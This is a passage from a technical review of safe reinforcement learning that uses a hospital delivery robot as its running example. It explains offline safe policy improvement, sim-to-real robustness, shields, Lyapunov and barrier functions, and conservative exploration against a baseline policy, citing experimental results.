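$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

The rest of the probability goes to whichever well-tested action looks best. With a threshold of 50, the robot keeps taking the passage on 1% of trips. If the lift looks better than the corridor, it takes the lift on the other 99%.

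Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid where a quarter of moves go in the wrong direction. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They ran 100,000 trials, each time generating a set of records, training each algorithm on it and measuring the resulting policy. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but it produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even from very large sets of records. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but stayed well short of the optimum. Baseline bootstrapping came near the optimum with enough data, and even the worst 1% of its policies were almost always at least as good as the old one.

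They also combined it with a neural network and tested it on a simulated helicopter task, with 300 runs per setting. An ordinary deep learner did significantly worse than the old policy on average, and its worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible score. With a threshold of 8 or more, even the worst tenth of the combined method's runs improved on the old policy.

The theory behind these results is much weaker than the results themselves. It promises that, with probability $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

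$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}} - \Delta,$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\Delta$ is the improvement predicted by the model. In the grid, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$, and there are 25 states and 4 actions. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a threshold of 20, which is one of the values they used, the first term comes to 128. A guarantee against losing more than about 128 points is worthless when no policy can score above 1. To bring that term down to 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 33 million.

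In practice, users choose the threshold by experiment, and the evidence that the method is safe comes more from tests than from the theorem. The version that did best in most of the tests has no such guarantee. It can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it, so it could stop using the passage if those ten trips had gone badly.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, try to narrow the gap by pooling records from situations that share the same unknown probability. If a robot's wheels slip equally often in every corridor, a trip down one corridor is evidence about all of them. In some tasks, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100. However, a wrong estimate also affects every corridor, and in three of their five tasks some runs produced a policy that performed worse than the old one. All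 stayed within the permitted loss, but in one task, a simulated taxi, the permitted loss was about 2,895.

Another weakness is that falling back on the old policy is safe only if that policy was safe to begin with, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They use the records to calculate a range for each transition probability, assume the worst values within those ranges, and remove any action that then carries too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. They also remove those actions from the old policy. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. In the largest, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with this protection beat the average run without it. Their method requires someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions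 are possible.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) requires less knowledge but gives a weaker guarantee. Its algorithm selects recorded episodes that look safe and trains a policy to imitate them. It uses 200 yes-or-no judgments about whether an episode exceeded its cost budget to determine whether it can certify that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe. The policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the algorithm issued a certificate on only four. The hospital needs a guarantee about the policy, but these certificates cover only the training data.

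### When the simulator is wrong

A policy that works perfectly in a simulator may fail on a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one. The usual precaution is *domain randomisation*, in which the agent trains in many versions of the simulator that differ in friction, weight and other properties, and learns a policy that does well on average across them. But a policy can meet a limit on average and still do badly in the one version that resembles the real world.

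As and colleagues propose a more pessimistic method, SPiDR, for problems with a separate cost that must stay within a limit. At each step several versions of the simulator predict the next state, and the algorithm raises the cost $c$ according to how much they disagree:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a).$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the predictions and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The agent learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. The reasoning is that a policy's real cost can exceed its simulated cost only by an amount that depends on the gap between simulator and reality. If the penalty is at least that large, a policy that stays within the limit in training will also do so on its first real run.

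SPiDR was compared with ordinary domain randomisation on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies were trained entirely in simulation, and each was then run on the real machine, five times for the car and ten for the robot. Both methods' policies met the cost limit in simulation, but in reality SPiDR's still met it while those from domain randomisation broke it by a wide margin. SPiDR's caution did not reduce reward much. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward, because the policies from domain randomisation were faster and often overshot the target.

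This is good evidence that careful training can carry over to hardware, though it comes from few trials on only two machines. The theorem is less reassuring, because nobody can measure the gap between simulator and reality without data from the real system, and SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. If every simulator leaves out the same thing, such as a wet floor, their predictions will all match and all be wrong. In a simulated race run by As and colleagues, the training simulator lacked some effects present in the test, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. That suggests some tolerance for missing effects, but the proof assumes that the mismatch is bounded and that $\lambda$ is large enough to cover it. The theorem also limits expected cost but sets no floor on reward.

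### What the records leave out

Records come from the real system, but they cover only what the old policy did. If the robot has always taken the main corridor, its records contain nothing about the passage. Importance sampling then underestimates any policy that uses the passage, as Thomas and colleagues note. The guarantee still holds, but the robot cannot learn to use the passage even if doing so would improve its performance.

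The candidate in the earlier example could pass its test only because the old policy had sent one trip in five down the passage. Those trips served as exploration, and some patients bore the risk. Learning from records does not remove this risk. It only means that the risk was taken earlier, when the records were made.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) shows how much the outcome can depend on the recorded data. The agent learns from demonstrations which states are safe, then continues learning online within those states. In a simple task of steering a point around a block, it never learned to reach the goal from fewer than 125 demonstrations. Its early failures led it to classify more and more states as unsafe, until it stayed at the start. Dropping recent failed episodes from its memory reduced the requirement to 25. But the method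 also needs demonstrations that deliberately break the rules, to show where the limits are. These can be collected harmlessly in a simulator, but collecting them in a hospital would mean crashing a real robot.

If nurses chose the routes, the probabilities $\pi_b$ that both main methods use are unknown. Simão estimates them from the records and proves that a guarantee relative to the nurses' real behaviour is still possible.

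### Systems that change

All these methods rely on the future resembling the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when it doesn't, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. Chandak and colleagues extended safe policy improvement to changing systems in 2020, but any such method requires an assumption about how the system changes.

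Suppose builders close the main corridor for six months. The robot's records no longer match the building. At 20 trips a day, collecting 500 new ones takes 25 days, and the robot has to follow some policy in the meantime. An engineer could update a simulator much sooner, if someone notices the change and knows its effects. On-line learners have trouble here too, because a guarantee to perform at least as well as the old policy gives no protection once that policy has stopped working.

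Perkins and Barto gave this kind of uncertainty as the reason to keep learning on-line. An agent that does not know in advance which problem it will face can adapt to the one it meets, while a policy trained to be safe in every simulated building may be needlessly slow in the actual one. Sometimes no policy will be safe in all the simulated buildings. As and colleagues accept that the only options then are a better simulator or safe on-line learning, and they suggest combining simulator training with safe exploration. SOOPER, a later method, does this by starting from simulator-trained policies and continuing to learn on the real system.

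## The view that only acceptable actions should be on offer

A policy that keeps learning on the real system can still try something bad, however well it was trained beforehand. Singh and colleagues proposed that engineers design the actions so that every available choice is acceptable. Any learning algorithm, even one that chooses at random, will then perform acceptably from its first step.

This view is attractive because nobody has to verify the learner. A neural network that changes after every trip is very hard to check, but a set of permitted actions may be simple enough to check once, before the first trip. Perkins and Barto made no assumptions about how the agent chooses, so their proofs hold whether it is learning, following an old policy or acting at random.

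### Mixing two safe controllers

Singh and colleagues worked on motion planning, where a robot has to reach a goal without touching the walls. They started from two controllers that already do this. Each follows a *harmonic function*, a smooth surface over the floor plan that solves Laplace's equation:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial y^2} = 0.$$

Such a surface has no hollows except at the goal, so a robot that always moves downhill can't get trapped in one on the way.

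The two surfaces differ at the walls. Under the *Dirichlet* condition, downhill leads straight away from a wall, and the robot gives obstacles a wide berth. Under the *Neumann* condition, downhill runs parallel to the wall, and the robot skirts it. The agent learns only a mixing weight $k(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each state:

$$\pi(s) = [1-k(s)]\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s).$$

A hospital robot with these actions could learn how closely to cut a corner, but it could not choose to drive into the wall.

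The safety proof is short. At a wall, $\pi_D$ points directly away from the wall and $\pi_N$ points along it, so no mixture of them can move the robot into the wall. Elsewhere the robot can stall only if the two directions cancel exactly, which the program can check for and prevent. Perkins and Barto warn that the proof doesn't generalise, because mixing two good controllers for some other task may lose the useful properties of both.

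Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in two rooms joined by a corridor. The robot learned to skirt the walls in the left-hand room and keep away from them in the right-hand one, and it reached the goal faster than either controller alone. A second learner, which chose raw accelerations, needed more than 20,000 trials to match what the first had achieved in 100. It crashed into the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6% better.

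Singh and colleagues gave no crash count for the mixing method. The omission matters because their proof does not strictly cover the robot they tested. The proof assumes the robot can change direction instantly, but the simulated robot had limited acceleration. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so an instruction to turn away comes too late if it is given at the wall. For such robots, Singh and colleagues claimed only that the method reduces the risk.

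### Actions that always make progress

Perkins and Barto make the idea more rigorous with *Lyapunov functions*, which engineers use to prove that a system will settle where they want it. A Lyapunov function $L$ gives each state a number that falls as the system runs, much as a rolling ball loses energy to friction. Perkins and Barto design the actions so that every one lowers $L$.

Their first theorem concerns a set of goal states $T$ and a function $L$ that is positive everywhere outside $T$. Suppose that every action available outside $T$ either takes the system into $T$ or lowers $L$ by at least some fixed $\Delta > 0$. Then from any state $s_t$ outside $T$, the system reaches $T$ within

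$$k = \lceil L(s_t)/\Delta \rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. To prove it, assume that the system has still not reached $T$ after $k$ steps. Each step must then have lowered $L$ by at least $\Delta$, so

$$L(s_{t+k}) \le L(s_t) - k\Delta \le 0.$$

But $L$ is positive outside $T$, so $s_{t+k}$ must be in $T$, which contradicts the assumption.

If $L$ starts at 10 and every action lowers it by at least 0.5, the system reaches the goal within 20 steps, whatever the agent chooses. If the hospital robot earns 100 points for arriving and loses 1 point per step, it therefore always scores at least 80. This minimum holds on every trip, so it is a stronger guarantee than the one on expected return that Li and colleagues require.

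The result is weaker when chance affects each step. In their second theorem, Perkins and Barto assume only that each step has some minimum probability of lowering $L$ by $\Delta$, and that $L$ has an upper limit. The system then reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, but there is no fixed deadline. If the upper limit is 10 and each step succeeds with probability 0.9, 20 successes in a row are certain to be enough, and any block of 20 steps has a 12% chance of being all successes. By this reasoning, it takes 720 steps to bring the bound on the probability of failure below 1%.

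Perkins and Barto tested the approach on a simulated robot arm with three joints. In their Experiment 8, the agent switched among five standard controllers, two of which fold the arm and never reach the goal by themselves. In Experiment 7 it had the same five, except that a reliable controller took over whenever one of the others would have failed to lower $L$ fast enough. Costs combine distance from the goal with motor effort, so lower is better:

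| | Experiment 7: every action lowers $L$ | Experiment 8: no such restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Early test cost | 445 | 2,219 |
| Late test cost | 320 | 284 |
| Late cost while learning | 353 | 442 |
| Worst single test trial | 2,412 | 244,510 |

The reliable controller alone incurs a penalty of 434, so the restricted learner began at about the level of a standard controller and ended about a quarter better. The early average of 2,219 has a margin of error of 1,900 because a few disastrous trials dominate it.

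The unrestricted learner's final policy had an 11% lower cost, but only in test trials, when the agent stopped exploring. During learning, one action in ten was random, and the restricted learner did better even at the end, because its random actions also made progress. The third row, rather than the second, therefore shows the cost for an agent that has to keep learning on the real system.

### Shields computed from a specification

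Designing such actions by hand takes skill. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) automated much of the work in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their *shield* is a program that blocks any action that could lead to a breach of a written specification. It can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice, or check each choice afterwards and replace it if necessary.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn to use as little energy as possible without knowing how energy use depends on the water level.

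The designer writes the rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is $G(\text{level} < 100)$, and the rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

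An algorithm then combines the rules with a rough model of the tank to make a game. An imaginary opponent chooses the water flows, within the limits of the model, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The algorithm marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state for every possible flow. The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

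The result is easy to check by hand. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 93 adds at most 6 litres in three seconds, which makes 99, but opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. The shield lets the valve close at 4 litres because at most 3 can drain away before it can open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the agent will never break the rules as long as the real system stays within the model. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. Convergence proofs, such as the one for Q-learning, still apply because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process with fewer actions. The agent then converges to the best policy the shield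 permits.

In their simulations, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Shielded learners also found the best policy for the water tank sooner. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a grid world with lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents earned high rewards early and slipped only a few times.

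Those few slips were possible because some shields allow a small risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that absolute safety may be unattainable, for example when a drone shares the air with aircraft that behave very erratically. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, could still keep the chance of an accident within the next $h$ steps at or below $\varepsilon$.

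The limit $\varepsilon$ does not cap the risk over the whole of learning. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a risky action that has a 10% chance of causing an accident, a safe alternative, and a limit of 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at each step because the agent could play safe from then on. An agent that takes it all four times has a $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ chance of an accident. Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because methods that keep track of earlier risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

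### Barrier functions for continuous motion

The tank's shield works through a finite list of states, but cars and robot arms move continuously. For these, engineers often use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $h(s_t)$ is not negative, then neither is $h(s_{t+1})$, and so on for every later step. With $\eta = 0.5$, a robot 8 metres from the stairwell must be at least 4 metres away after the next step and 2 metres after the one after that. It can get closer and closer, but it never goes over the edge.

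Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, placed a filter based on this rule between the learner and the machine. The learner proposes an action $u$, and the filter adds the smallest correction $a$ that satisfies the rule:

$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon}\; \|a\| + K\epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) - \epsilon.$$

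Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after taking $u + a$. The shortfall $\epsilon$ has a very large penalty $K$, so the filter allows a shortfall only when the motors are too weak to satisfy the rule fully.

The filter needs a model of the machine to predict $s_{t+1}$. Cheng and colleagues start from a rough model and correct it with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that learns from the errors in past predictions and estimates its own uncertainty. The filter assumes the worst value within the uncertainty band. As data accumulate, the band narrows and the filter restricts the learner less.

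If the filter never needs a shortfall, the system provably stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$. The band must hold for every prediction at once to cover the whole of learning, so a 95% guarantee needs more than the two standard deviations that are enough for a single prediction.

In one simulation, a motor had to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the rough model overstated both the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms kept the pendulum within the limit throughout training when they used the filter, but let it go far outside the limit when they didn't. In another simulation, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line. It always kept at least 2 metres from its neighbours with the filter, but almost every trial without the filter had a collision, even late in training.

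The learner also has to take the corrections into account. If it proposes an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around the obstacle, an update based on the proposal uses an action that was never taken. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second network to reproduce past corrections and add its output to the learner's proposals. By the end of their pendulum experiment, the filter no longer had to intervene. *FAITH* (2026), which learns the filter from data, reports that returns fell when the learner trained without allowing for the filter's effects. When training did allow for them, a standard algorithm using a finished FAITH filter was safe 99.98% of the time in one environment and 100% in another.

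### What the designer has to know

An obvious objection is that someone who knows enough to rule out every bad action may know enough to build a simulator and train the agent there. Perkins and Barto largely conceded this for systems with fully known dynamics. The objection seems weaker for the water tank, whose designers knew the range of the flows but not how the level affected energy use. The shield needed only the range of the flows, and the agent could learn the effect on energy use on-line. The approach makes most sense for tasks like this, where it is much easier to describe what is dangerous than what is best.

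Even so, the necessary knowledge can be hard to get. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, say there is no systematic way to find a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system. They train a neural network to act as one by penalising it wherever it breaks the conditions. One condition is that $L$ must fall, and in a pendulum test their function still broke it in places, though less often than two rival methods did. Perkins and Barto's theorem does not allow exceptions. The network also learns alongside the policy, so it cannot protect the first trials. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, also say the key challenge is finding a suitable function without a good model.

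Cheng and colleagues assume that someone supplies a valid safe set, which they admit is difficult to compute. For the hospital robot, the set has to account for speed as well as position. "Anywhere short of the stairs" isn't valid, because a robot 1 metre from the top step and moving at 2 metres per second can't stop in time.

Several groups now try to learn the model during training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from data and computes a shield that is safe for every value in those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence during learning, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the ranges narrow. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to extend the safe region and another to certify it, for the same reason that Thomas and colleagues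 tested their policies on fresh records. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rebuilds its shield every 1,000 episodes and counts the unsafe episodes during training.

A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of its model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the controller wins automatically as soon as the environment does something the model rules out, so the guarantee no longer holds after that. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield against collisions can't ensure that the vision system recognises an object correctly.

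Restricting actions also cannot prevent a violation that exists before the first action. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a widely used set of test tasks replaced users' chosen starting positions for simulated quadrotors without warning. As a result, about a third of the two-dimensional episodes and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones began outside the permitted angles.

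### Margins that exclude good policies

At the 1993 workshop, Cohn worried that Singh's approach might need too wide a safety margin. The restriction did make the final policy worse, by 6% in the experiments by Singh and colleagues and by 11% on the robot arm. Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiments show how this happens. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent had to build up energy by swinging it back and forth. In the safest version, every action added energy. That agent brought the pendulum upright in every trial and never took longer than 35.2 seconds, while the agent with the least built-in knowledge succeeded in only half of its first ten test trials.

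After training, however, the restricted agent took 21.0 seconds on average and the unrestricted agent took 18.7. The fastest method sometimes pushes against the swing to turn the pendulum around sooner, which briefly removes energy. Pushing this way isn't dangerous. The rule excluded it only because the rule measured progress by energy, and a different Lyapunov function might have allowed it.

This is less of a problem for shields because they block only actions that could be unsafe according to the model, so a more precise model gives a narrower margin. If the tank's designers knew that the inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, the valve could safely open at 96 litres instead of 93.

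The amount of risk the designer accepts also affects performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would blow it off course. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the zero-risk agent, but they had more accidents than the zero-risk agent.

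These losses are modest, but the tasks were small simulations, and the designers had chosen the restrictions well. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent learn its task.

### Safe behaviour that achieves nothing

Shields and barrier functions usually prevent particular events, such as collisions, but don't guarantee a minimum return. One of the two algorithms that Cheng and colleagues tested on the line of cars never learned to drive well, although the filter kept it from hitting anything.

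A filter can even cause poor performance. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that adding one to a stable controller can make the system run in circles, drift away without limit or come to rest in the wrong place. If a trolley stands directly between the hospital robot and the ward, the controller may keep ordering the robot forward while the filter cancels each order, so the robot stays safe but never delivers the medicine. Chen and colleagues adjust the controller and the filter together to avoid this. In simulated obstacle avoidance, they removed these unwanted resting places without giving up safety, although their method covers only linear systems.

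Lyapunov actions don't have this problem because each one brings the goal closer. A shield can avoid it too if the specification includes a deadline. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can enforce "reach the target within 30 minutes" because a finite record is enough to show that the agent broke the rule. A shield can't enforce "reach the target eventually", since the agent could always arrive later.

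A deadline is a performance floor that still leaves room to explore. Suppose the hospital robot has 20 minutes to reach the ward, the main corridor takes at most 12, and trying an unfamiliar side door and coming back takes at most 4. The shield would let the robot try the door at the start, since it could still arrive within 16 minutes, but would block a second detour if only 14 minutes remained. This requires a known upper limit on the time the corridor takes. If a bed might block the corridor for an hour, no action is certain to meet the deadline, so no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the requirement in such cases.

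## The view that the learner must never do worse than the policy in use

If a bed may block the corridor for an hour, no shield can guarantee delivery within 20 minutes. The hospital could still require the learner to do about as well as the robot's current program. The learner can always meet this requirement by running that program.

### The case for a relative floor

Most systems that people want to improve already work to some degree. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a reliable but possibly suboptimal baseline policy is common in marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics. This baseline gives the designer a level of performance that users already accept and a policy to fall back on. Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022) give the example of traffic lights in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*. A new controller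 might improve traffic at one junction, but if it performs much worse while it learns, it could jam a whole city.

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company called Zonlex, whose engineers have tuned its web page for years. The manager suspects that other pages would earn more, but the company can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. It could test new pages on 10% of its visitors. But if the best two pages earn nearly the same, finding the winner may take too long, and the company may miss the improvement if it stops early.

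Wu and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, researchers in safe reinforcement learning had not considered constraints on return that hold during learning. Singh and colleagues had made much the same complaint 23 years earlier.

### Saving up for experiments

Zonlex's problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem. In each round the agent picks one of several actions and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on later rounds. Let $\mu_a$ be the expected reward of action $a$, $\mu_0$ that of the baseline action, and $\alpha$ the permitted shortfall. Wu and colleagues require

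$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

The left side minus the right side is the *budget*, which must never become negative.

Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 0.5 per round, the permitted shortfall is 10%, and an untried action may earn nothing. The agent must average at least 0.45 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to its surplus, and a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.45. After nine baseline rounds, the agent can try the action once, because it has earned 4.5 and the requirement for ten rounds is $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$.

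The crudest way to use this budget is to play the baseline until the budget covers the largest total loss an ordinary learner could plausibly suffer, and then switch to that learner. Wu and colleagues call this method BudgetFirst. It wastes many rounds on the baseline because the learner usually doesn't lose that much.

Their algorithm, *Conservative UCB*, calculates a confidence interval for the reward of each action and proposes the action with the highest upper bound, as the standard UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm does. It then calculates what the budget would be after this action if every non-baseline action were worth only its lower bound. If the result is not negative, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds to the budget.

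In the example, suppose that the new action has a true average reward of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1. With the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two confidence intervals and $\delta = 0.05$, the lower bound stays at zero for about the first 90 trials, so each of these trials requires nine baseline rounds. After that the lower bound rises, which also increases the credit for earlier trials. If the observed average stays at 0.6, the agent stops needing the baseline at around trial 650, after about 1,470 baseline rounds.

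Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline worth 0.5 alongside four other actions, one worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. When allowed to fall 10% short of the baseline, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as unrestricted UCB. A rival algorithm that only had to meet this minimum in the last round had lower regret, but it fell below the minimum in early rounds.

### When actions have lasting effects

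In a bandit, a bad trial affects only one round. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a baseline guarantee is much harder to meet in reinforcement learning, because an action may lose no reward at first and still lead to states in which the agent can't perform well. For example, a hospital robot that tries an unfamiliar lift may end up on the wrong floor.

Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget either. In the bandit, nine baseline rounds always build up enough budget for a trial, but on the wrong floor the robot's usual program may collect no reward for a long time, while the requirement keeps rising as if the robot had never left the main corridor.

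These effects also make it unclear what the learner's performance should be compared with. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* considers four conditions and rejects three.

One possibility is to compare long-run averages. Let $g(\pi)$ be the average reward per step if policy $\pi$ ran forever. The condition would be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} g(\pi_i) \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,g(\pi_b),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy in use at step $i$ and $\pi_b$ is the baseline. But a long-run average ignores how a policy starts. A robot that spends its first two hours recharging and then delivers perfectly has an excellent long-run average, although the ward gets no medicine for two hours.

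Comparing the rewards actually received would avoid this. Let $R_t$ be the learner's total reward over the first $t$ steps, and $R_t^{b}$ the total that the baseline would have received. The learner would then need

$$R_t \ge (1-\alpha)\,R_t^{b} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

However, bad luck can break this condition even if the agent acts perfectly. Suppose the best policy earns 1 point with probability 0.6 and the baseline with probability 0.5, and both otherwise earn nothing. An agent that follows the best policy from the start still has a $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$ chance of being behind after one round. An allowance for luck would have to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, making the condition looser over time.

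This objection is weaker in a version that Wu and colleagues consider, where the baseline always gives the same reward and no action gives a negative reward. An agent can then guarantee its actual total reward by collecting reward from the baseline before it tries other actions, as in the nine-round example.

Taking the expected value of both sides removes the effect of luck. The learner's side would then be an average over every way the learning process could have gone, but the agent experiences only one of these. It could build a model of its environment and simulate its own learning many times, but the computation would be prohibitive and the error in the estimated total would grow with time. The average would also let good runs offset bad ones, which doesn't help a hospital that gets only one run.

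The condition that survives takes the policies actually played as given:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid \pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_t^{b}\right].$$

In other words, if someone repeated the same sequence of policies many times, the average total reward would have to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. Averaging removes the luck in the rewards, but the policies still depend on random data, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. When the task has separate episodes, the left side becomes the sum of the values $V^{\pi_j}$, and the condition has the same form as the one for bandits.

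### How CUCRL2 checks a policy

CUCRL2, the main algorithm in the same paper, applies this condition to tasks that never reset. It is a conservative version of the earlier algorithm UCRL2 and works in stages.

At the start of each stage, CUCRL2 uses all the data so far to calculate a range for every reward and transition probability. These ranges define a set of plausible models of the environment. CUCRL2 finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward in the most favourable of these models. Ordinary UCRL2 would run that policy immediately, but CUCRL2 first evaluates it in the least favourable model, which gives a pessimistic estimate, $g^-$, of its average reward.

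A policy that runs for $T$ steps then earns at least $T g^- - c$, where $c$ allows for losses while it settles down, such as the time to get back from the wrong floor. The baseline earns at most $t g_b + c_b$ in $t$ steps. Leaving out small computational errors, the condition holds if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(T_j\,g_j^- - c_j\right) \ge (1-\alpha)\left(t\,g_b + c_b\right),$$

where $T_j$ is the length of stage $j$ and $t$ is the total length of all $k$ stages. If the new policy passes this test, CUCRL2 runs it for the whole stage. If not, it runs the baseline, and the data from that stage still improve the model.

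A stage in CUCRL2 ends once the agent has taken some action in some state about as often as in all earlier stages combined, so its length can't be known in advance. CUCRL2 therefore also limits each stage to one step more than the previous one, and tests the policy against that limit.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* tests CUCRL2 on a simulated shop with random demand and room for six items. The best policy earns 0.603 a month on average and the baseline 0.565. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 stayed with the baseline at first, then alternated between it and new policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It met the condition throughout the first 15,000 steps at every shortfall tested. UCRL2 often violated the condition, especially when the permitted shortfall was small.

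The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. A robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken a wheel will not reach the ward again, so the proof doesn't cover the accidents a hospital probably fears most.

CUCRL2 also needs a model of every state and action, which is practical only for small problems. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* replaces the model with importance sampling. Its algorithm reweights episodes recorded under all earlier policies to estimate what a new policy would earn, and uses the lower end of the estimate in the budget test. This works for continuous movements, but only if every candidate policy behaves enough like the ones already tried.

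Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, used a similar method on the shop problem and found that the performance floor, meant to limit losses from exploration, also limited losses from a badly designed learner. They restricted their learner to simple linear policies, which suited the problem badly. Without a floor, it did worse than the baseline for all 10,000 steps, but it stayed close to the baseline when its shortfall was limited to 10%.

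### What a running total permits

Every guarantee so far in this section applies to a running total, so the learner can build up a very large budget of surplus points. Suppose the hospital robot follows the main corridor for a year, 20 trips a day, and the hospital accepts a shortfall of 20%. Each trip scores 75 when only 60 is required, so the budget grows to $7{,}300 \times 15 = 109{,}500$ points. The robot could then score zero on 1,825 consecutive trips, about three months without a delivery, and still meet the guarantee. A sensible learner would abandon a failing policy much sooner, but the guarantee does not require it to.

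Azize and Gaizi consider loosening the condition further by checking the total only at regular intervals, because they think a constant check is often too strict in practice. With a check every ten rounds, the agent in the bandit example could take its free trial in round 1, before building up any surplus, and make up the loss by playing the baseline in the next nine.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the total expected loss against the baseline to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of time. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, this allowance doubles, while a 10% allowance grows a thousandfold.

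### A floor for every episode

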